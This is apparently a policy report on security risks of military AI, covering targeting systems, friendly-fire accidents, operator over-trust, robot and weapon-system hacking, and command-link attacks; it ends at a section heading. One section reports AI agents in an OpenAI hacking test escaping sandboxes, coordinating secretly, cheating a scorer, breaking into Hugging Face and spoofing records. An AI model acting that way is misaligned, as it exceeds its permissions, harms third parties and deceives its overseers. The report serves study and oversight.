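# Security risks of military-grade AI systems, and the case for strict security obligations

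## What counts as military-grade AI, and what can go wrong with it?

Military-grade AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or police use in weapons, target selection or command. A broader definition also includes general-purpose models whose capabilities could cause harm on a military scale, whoever runs them. The term has no agreed legal definition, and the definition a law uses determines which companies and agencies it binds.

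Armed forces have used AI for decades. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) traces American military AI back to a program of the late 1980s that planned the transport of troops and supplies. Two events in 2017 shaped most of what came later. The Pentagon founded Project Maven to help analysts find objects in drone footage, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design that led to general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. By 2026, officers could question Maven in ordinary language through a commercial model. The paper also points out that such models opened military AI to states too small to train their own, since those states can license one.

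### Three kinds of system

The most familiar military-grade AI systems are armed or mobile machines. Russian forces have made wide use in Ukraine of the Lancet, a drone that seeks out a target and crashes into it, and that reportedly has AI targeting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military AI systems from nine countries and marks 14 of them as deployed. Its data end in 2024 and cover only what governments and makers have disclosed, so the true number is surely higher by now. Police robots also belong in this category. Some police departments send Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot into buildings ahead of officers. It carries cameras but no gun, and it moves among people under remote or partly automatic control.

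Decision-support systems gather data and propose targets or actions to a person, who decides. They do not move or fire anything themselves. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, flags possible targets, compares the available weapons and gives a commander options. It also helps assess the damage after a strike. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying unnamed sources of the Washington Post, reports that before the American attack on Iran, Maven produced hundreds of possible targets, gave exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Russia, China and Israel have similar systems, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find American bases.

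Whether decision support belongs in the same category as weapons is disputed. In its submissions to the United Nations, the United States has defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Critics object that this could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which are old and predictable. The definition also leaves out Maven, because a person approves the strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose a definition with two requirements. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings the typical risks, such as misreading targets in unfamiliar surroundings, and at least one of its learned functions must contribute to decisions about lethal force, or to advice on them, with or without human oversight. This definition is better for security purposes, because an attacker who can alter the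 target list a commander works from may not need to tamper with the weapon.

General-purpose models with dangerous capabilities are the third kind. They would fail the second test, but they can be dangerous even without a military customer. Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted access to it, because models of this class can find security holes in software faster than the best human hackers. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports Anthropic's estimate that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level.

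A fair objection to including them is that "dangerous capability" has no clear boundary. Finding a flaw in a power company's software, for example, is also something the company's own security staff would want a model to do. Any law that covers this third kind needs a measured threshold, and at present developers largely set their own.

### How such a system is built and run

A trained model is in effect a very large mathematical function, y = f(x, w). Here x is the input (a video frame, an officer's typed question), y is the output (the label "truck", a ranked list of targets), and w is the model weights, the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which output each input produces. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Because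 nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, nobody can read the finished weights and say with confidence what the model will do with an input unlike anything in its training.

When training ends, the model's weights, w, are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

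Deployment means running the file, whether on a chip inside a drone, on a server in a classified data centre or behind a company's online service. Later updates replace the weights or the software around them, and each update can fix faults or introduce new ones. The command link is the radio, satellite or network channel that carries orders to the system and reports from it. If the link fails, a drone may return home, circle or carry on alone, depending on what its designers chose.

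Several organisations usually share this work. The developer trains the model or builds the system around it. If a separate company builds the system, that company is the integrator. The operator is the force or agency that deploys and commands the system. In Maven at the start of the Iran war, Anthropic had trained the language model, the data company Palantir had built the platform, and the US military operated it. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes Palantir as reportedly the main technology contractor, a role Google gave up after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Any of the three can introduce a weakness, and the operator may be unable to inspect the other two's work. Mishra and colleagues make the broader point that national security now depends in part on the business decisions of a few technology firms.

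### How much of it is in use

Maven is the clearest example of the scale at which military AI is used. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026 hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the system's help, and 13,000 within a month. That averages roughly 430 a day, consistent with the 300 to 500 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated for the American strikes after three weeks. In September, a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

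These figures measure activity, and outsiders can't work out from them how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many proposals officers rejected, or how many were wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. That may well be true, but outsiders can't work out an error rate from it either.

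Commercial models are spreading through the rest of the Pentagon. Staff can use several of them through GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the "AI-first" memo of January 2026 pushed the services to adopt AI more widely. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), has set up a task force to work out how models from OpenAI, Google and others can run safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder takes this from Politico, which cites three people familiar with the effort. The NSA's AI Security Center is to supply most of the technical expertise. Models on these networks will handle the material that foreign intelligence services most want to read.

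The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that its budget would rise from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to a requested $55 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much. She added that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was not designed for that pace. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needs updating, according to The Cipher Brief.

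Congress had not granted the money by early December. The administration had placed most of it in a separate $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee called this route "risky and uncoordinated" and put $1 billion for DAWG into its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion in its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*. Neither committee's bill is law. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that reconciliation appears to be at a dead end, with temporary government funding due to run out on 11 December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing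 risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year on stopgap funding, which normally holds programmes near the previous year's level.

So citing the $55 billion as spending is wrong, at least for now. But even the House figure would more than quadruple the group's budget. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in place by October 2027. The president can create such a command on his own authority, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

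### Four ways to harm

A military AI system can lead to civilian deaths or wrecked infrastructure in at least four ways, and a security law would prevent some of them far better than others.

In a hijack, an unauthorised party takes control of the system or steers what it does. In the notation above, the attacker can change x by feeding the model false input, change w by tampering with the weights, or leave the model alone and forge orders on the command link. Security duties exist to prevent this, and authenticated links, checks that nobody has altered the weights and strict limits on who may install updates all make a hijack harder. False input is especially difficult to guard against, because an enemy can place it in the world without touching the system. Decision-support systems are particularly exposed because they work better with more data. Homeland Security Newswire notes that this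 tempts armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources.

Theft means that someone copies the weights or other secrets. The system keeps working for its owner, who may notice nothing. Security duties address theft as directly as hijack, and getting them right the first time arguably matters more for theft, because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas an operator can regain control of a hijacked drone or shut it down. A duty to guard weights has two limits. First, a rival can use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, to get much of its ability without seeing the weights. Michael told the May hearing that China copies American models this way for a fraction of the price and strips out their safeguards. He was arguing for his own department's programme, but the method is real and calls for limiting access to models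 as well as protecting the files. Second, some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so those weights are no longer secret.

Malfunction is harmful behaviour that no attacker caused. The system produces a wrong output even though the input is genuine, the orders are authentic and the weights are the ones the developer shipped. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Better security would not fix that model. Security duties help with malfunction only in part, mostly through measures required for other reasons, such as complete logs, controlled updates and a reliable way to switch the system off. When a system gives a false lead, investigators need a trustworthy record of its inputs to tell a bad inference from planted data, because the two call for very different responses. Such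 leads can have serious consequences. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

The last route is misuse by a lawful commander, a person with legitimate authority over the system who orders a harmful use of it. The order may be illegal, or it may be legal but still terrible. Security duties do little to prevent this, because a well-secured system carries out bad orders as reliably as good ones and keeps out anyone who might want to interfere.

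The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about this fourth route. According to A News, it centred on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Michael described the company's terms more broadly, saying they ruled out battlefield management, weapons development and the direction of interceptions. He also said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted "all lawful use". Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The White House later overruled the Pentagon on the NSA, and the agency's revised contract restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens. Both sides relied on contract terms and government orders, and better encryption would not have settled the dispute.

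Securing a military AI system and preventing its misuse can conflict. A developer that can cut off its model has some check on a commander who abuses it, but to the operator, this gives an outside party power over a system in use during a war. One person familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready.

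## How do these systems cause harm when nobody attacks them?

Malfunctions in military AI often begin when the surroundings differ from the training data, sensors give false readings, operators trust the output too much, or machines affect one another in unplanned ways. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can also pursue a goal in ways nobody authorised.

### Unfamiliar surroundings and false readings

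An image classifier gives each of its labels a raw score, z, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The usual formula is the softmax, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where p_i is the share for label i and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a model has only the labels "truck", "tank" and "launcher", and it scores an image of a combine harvester 2, 5 and 1. The softmax then gives "tank" 94 percent. That number measures only how far "tank" outscored the other two labels, and an operator who reads it as the chance that the object is a tank will be badly misled. Developers can add an "unknown" label or a check for odd inputs, but they have to tune those on examples too, and the inputs in a war will differ from those examples.

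An experimental US Air Force targeting algorithm was right only about 25 percent of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, he called it a good example of "brittle" AI, which cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A year earlier, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, had traced the problem to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles and distances. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to collect the missing images, but an air force may have few images other than overhead ones, and it can't control the conditions in which it photographs enemy launchers.

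*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that the Pentagon should approve each model for a specific use, after statistical tests under that mission's conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing of this kind. The advice is sound, but testers can only cover the conditions they think of, and better security would not help them think of more.

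A false sensor reading causes a different failure. The model may process its input correctly, but the input is wrong because a lens is dirty, a position signal has drifted or a transponder has lost power. Retraining the model doesn't fix these faults, but a second, independent source of information helps if someone has time to consult it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by its speed, height and flight path. In 2003 the computer used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But its crews depended on its classifications much as the users of a modern targeting system do.

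On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry identified several contributing causes in findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded radio query, had probably failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the query modes. Much of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of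 the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer showed a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it fired at what the computer had classified as a threat.

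The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticised a largely automatic operating method that taught operators to trust the software, and it recommended more human control. The report's figures help explain why so much trust was a mistake. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the computer mislabelled only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. That would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all missile alarms would be false, even though the computer classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.99 percent of the time.

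Access control would not have prevented these losses, because every operator was authorized. Authentication even contributed to the Tornado's loss. The transponder is meant to prove that an aircraft is friendly, and when it failed, the missing reply counted as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. A working link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado, because someone with more information could have ordered the battery to hold fire. For the F/A-18, the most useful change would have been a default that required a separate human order for every launch. That default would slow the response to a real ballistic missile, which leaves very little time to react. The designers had included automatic mode for that reason.

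A Patriot system may also have caused a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot is generally blamed, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Officials acknowledged friendly fire but said no more pending an investigation, so the incident is weak evidence about automation for now.

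### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa, a computerised Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector and fired along its own line of guns, killing nine soldiers. People still cite the accident in arguments about killer robots, usually as a software failure, but the evidence that software caused it is poor.

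A military spokesman said in the first days that the gun seemed to have jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and that the army assumed a mechanical problem. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, didn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials in the 1990s, and that it had knocked down the steel poles and rope that testers put up to stop it from swinging. In January 2008, the defence minister announced that the official inquiry had blamed a mechanical fault, a small pin that had sheared.

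The inquiry's finding deserves more weight than Young's account because the inquiry examined the gun and he did not. But his account is relevant to the remedy whichever side is right. The gun's twin barrels together fire roughly 18 rounds a second, too fast for a shouted order to stop them in time. A strong physical block on how far the gun can turn would protect against both a broken pin and a software fault. Passwords and encrypted links would not help in either case. A record of the commands that reached the motors could have narrowed the dispute over the cause.

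### Operators who trust the output too much

Patriot crews learned in training to trust their system, but people seem to trust language models without any training. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research which found that people who use these models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and confirms what they already believed. Neither finding comes from a war room, where officers have more training than ordinary users but less time.

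The best-documented military case so far involves a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the Iran war in the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

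The error began when a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn this answer into a formal report, and this second step may have done more damage than the first. An officer may doubt a chatbot's answer, but the same claim in the usual report format looks as if an analyst has already checked it.

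The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Homeland Security Newswire gives Iran as the destination, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound.

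The analyst apparently had permission to see the data, so stricter access control would not have stopped the report. A label marking the claim as unverified machine output might have stopped it, if the label had stayed with the claim from the chatbot to the commander. A rule requiring a second person to check such a claim against the original intercept before anyone launches aircraft might also have stopped it. No common rule of this kind exists. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and several sources said younger analysts were the most likely to accept an answer without enough scrutiny. Some officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster, and a checking rule will not last long if commanders reward speed.

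People were also quick to blame AI for the American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign attribute it to human error. The two explanations are closer than they seem. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

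Maven can list targets faster without making the checks faster. In the first month of the Iran campaign, the pace was roughly 430 targets a day. At that pace, spending one hour checking each target would take 54 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If the force has fewer qualified people, it must either slow down or check less, and checking less can make the result worse even if the model makes no errors.

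### Machines that interact badly

Two US Navy drone boat accidents in 2025 happened during tests, with no enemy nearby. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled off the coast of California. While officials worked on a fix, a second drone boat ran into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, and the captain ended up in the sea. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

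Testing each component separately will often miss a fault like this. The boat's controls and the autonomy software may each work alone but conflict over which is in control or what a message means. Stopping is usually safest for a faulty vehicle, but in this collision the stalled boat became an obstacle in the other's path. A useful stop command therefore has to reach every vehicle in the group and direct the working ones to keep clear. A person nearby also needs a way to cut the engine that bypasses the faulty software. Secure engineering would help somewhat, because programs are less likely to misinterpret each other's messages when those messages are authenticated and follow a strict format. If hundreds of boats shared the same faulty software, they could all fail together (a correlated failure).

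### Agents that exceed their scope

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the result is added to the model's next input. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an attack on Hugging Face, but it is classed here as a malfunction because no person ordered it.

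OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

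*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

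The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. In OpenAI's trials, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions online. METR and Redwood put more weight on the scorer, the program that grades the answers. They found that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. If that is right, the theft of answers explains the start of the episode better than the rest. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

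Training had rewarded this sort of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt a task, scores the attempt with a reward R, and adjusts the weights w to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to R × ∇_w log p_w(a), where p_w(a) is the probability that the model with weights w takes the series of actions a. This expression has no term for whether the actions were permitted. If an agent cheats and the grader misses it, R is high and the cheating becomes more likely. OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed its training records. One agent asked to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received full credit. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed the surrounding systems without authorisation.

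OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In May, the agents first used a shared software service to leave one another messages, and an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access that month. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

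OpenAI had stopped the tests once before the break-in, but this wasn't enough. It had repaired the openings without finding out why the agents kept looking for them, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. OpenAI noticed the next stage on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and only because agents were attacking its own infrastructure. It linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July, stopped the evaluation, and disclosed the incident the next day. On 25 July it shut down all training and use of the research model.

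Ordinary access control had little effect on how the agents organised themselves, because they built the first message board with login details that OpenAI had given them for legitimate use. Stricter control would have helped at later stages, when the agents also used passwords and keys that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed on the internet. But the larger failure was in containment, because a single shared service connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and also offered a way out of them. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw does not give access to everything.

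Monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the act. OpenAI tested its commercial review system, which uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, on a set of records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another experiment, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products cut the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results, from tests it designed after it knew what to look for. They also suggest that the danger for armed forces is greatest when they use a model without the usual refusals, as these models roughly were. A military cyber unit may want such a model, and it would then depend almost entirely on its barriers, its monitors and its readiness to stop a run.

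Outsiders can confirm only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the investigators could not query the main model and had to analyse much of the material with GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators reported that one AI-written summary played down an agent's plainly deceptive conduct.

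Records of what the agents did can also be unreliable. noze reports that METR found spoofed material in 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use. These claims can both be true if OpenAI kept a separate record that the agents could not alter. Any operator of such agents needs a record of this kind.

Anthropic has reported incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR's count is little help in estimating how often such incidents happen, because nobody has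 published how many agent runs went as intended, and companies can count only the incidents they notice.

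## How can an attacker hijack or mislead a system in the field?

An attacker can target five parts of a military AI system: the platform's software, the command link, the navigation and other sensors, the model, and the person who reads the output. As a rough rule, attacks that give more control need more access. For example, an attacker who takes over a drone's computer can fly the drone, while one who plants a false story online needs no access to the system but can't be sure an analyst's software will pick it up. Data poisoning and backdoors are a separate route, since an attacker introduces them before the system is delivered.

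### The platform's software

Besides its AI model, a drone or missile battery runs a lot of ordinary software for the engine, radio, cameras and weapon. An attacker with administrator rights over that software needs no knowledge of machine learning to alter the video before it reaches the model or to replace the model's output.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), provides the fullest public evidence on how hard such a takeover is. It is based on reports by military test teams that tried to break into selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, most of them still in development, and on interviews with officials from nine large weapon programmes.

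Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had a flaw that an enemy could use to ruin a mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software with the factory password still in place, which the testers looked up online. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a Pentagon test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy can spend months trying.

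Operators often failed to notice intrusions. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. When another team forced a reboot, the operators suspected nothing because their system often crashed for no clear reason. On a third system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Known flaws also went unfixed in one programme, which had corrected only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier assessment. Its officials blamed contractor error.

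Many programme officials, including some whose systems nobody had tested, told GAO that their systems were secure and pointed to the controls they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for the testers' deadlines and budget limits, which a real enemy would not face. The testers' argument is stronger, since one team had only 41 hours with its system. The Pentagon sent GAO only technical comments on the draft report. A spokesperson, Major Audricia Harris, said afterwards that the department was "continuously strengthening" its defences, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Audricia Harris*.

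GAO picked the nine programmes in its review for variety, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate for the whole arsenal. Engineers may also have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. The review predates most of the AI systems now in use, but those systems run on the same kind of software and often connect to the same older networks.

In one of several follow-ups, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing during development and better access to experts, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A contractor is responsible only for what the contract says, so GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programmes how to write such requirements, with tests for accepting or rejecting the work. The Army did so in March 2022. The Navy and Marine Corps still have not, and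 in May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's cyber assessment programme went from ten authorised civilian posts to five within a month, then back up to nine by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. These follow-ups count contracts, guidance and staff, so they don't show whether American weapons are easier or harder to break into than in 2017. A public answer would need another review of break-in tests.

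The standard defences are unique passwords, encrypted internal traffic, software that accepts only signed updates, and someone who reads the logs. Flaws are harder to fix quickly in a weapon than in an office computer. GAO notes that a faulty update that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile system. Officials of one programme said they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months because the system was so complex. So some weapons operate for long periods with flaws their owners know about. If a law set a short repair deadline without funding the testing, programmes would either miss the deadline or install fixes that cause malfunctions.

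### The Unitree robots

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells four-legged and humanoid robots at prices that police forces and universities can afford. In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of several models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes two mistakes behind the flaw. All the robots protected their Bluetooth setup messages with the same built-in keys, which were already public. The setup software also ran text from those messages as commands with full administrator rights.

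An attacker only needs to be within Bluetooth range to install hidden software on the robot that sends out data and blocks later repairs. A hijacked robot can also attack others nearby, so this could become a correlated failure that spreads by itself. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, attributes the exposure of so many models to their shared firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says any real spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

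Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing one of the vulnerable models, the Unitree Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force ignored his attempts to warn it. BeyondMachines, a security news site, says the trial covered armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches, and that China's army has deployed Unitree robots. Red Hot Cyber reports less precisely that the company's robots have reached prisons and American military bases. None of these outlets reports that anyone attacked a police or military robot, so the known harm is limited to exposure to attack.

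Unitree's response was slow. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify that any released firmware fixes them. One of the two can again spread from robot to robot, but Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

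### The command link

An attacker who can forge orders on the command link can steer the vehicle, or fire its weapon if the link carries that order, without touching its software. The attacker needs a transmitter that reaches the vehicle and a way past the authentication. The usual protection is a message authentication code. The ground station computes a short tag, t = MAC(k, m, c), from a secret key k, the order m and a counter c, and sends it with the order. The vehicle computes the tag again with its own copy of k and rejects the order if the two tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of succeeding, which is negligible. The counter lets the vehicle reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

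So a sensible attacker goes after the key, perhaps by stealing it from a ground station or extracting it from a crashed drone, which is why each drone should have its own key. Or he looks for unprotected traffic. *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, Wall Street Journal, 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to record live video from American Predator drones, because the video was not encrypted. There was no sign that the militants could fly the drones.

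Cryptography doesn't prevent jamming, in which an attacker drowns the signal in noise. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and treated Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. Both sides have since flown drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. They have also given drones enough autonomy to finish an attack after losing the link. Without a link, a drone can't receive forged orders, but it also can't receive a genuine order to stop, so the rest of the attack depends entirely on its sensors and model.

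Jamming a drone's link also gives the attacker some control over the drone. If he knows how it is programmed to react to a lost link, he knows what it will do next. If he can also feed it a false position, he may be able to choose where it lands.

### Navigation, and the drone that Iran captured

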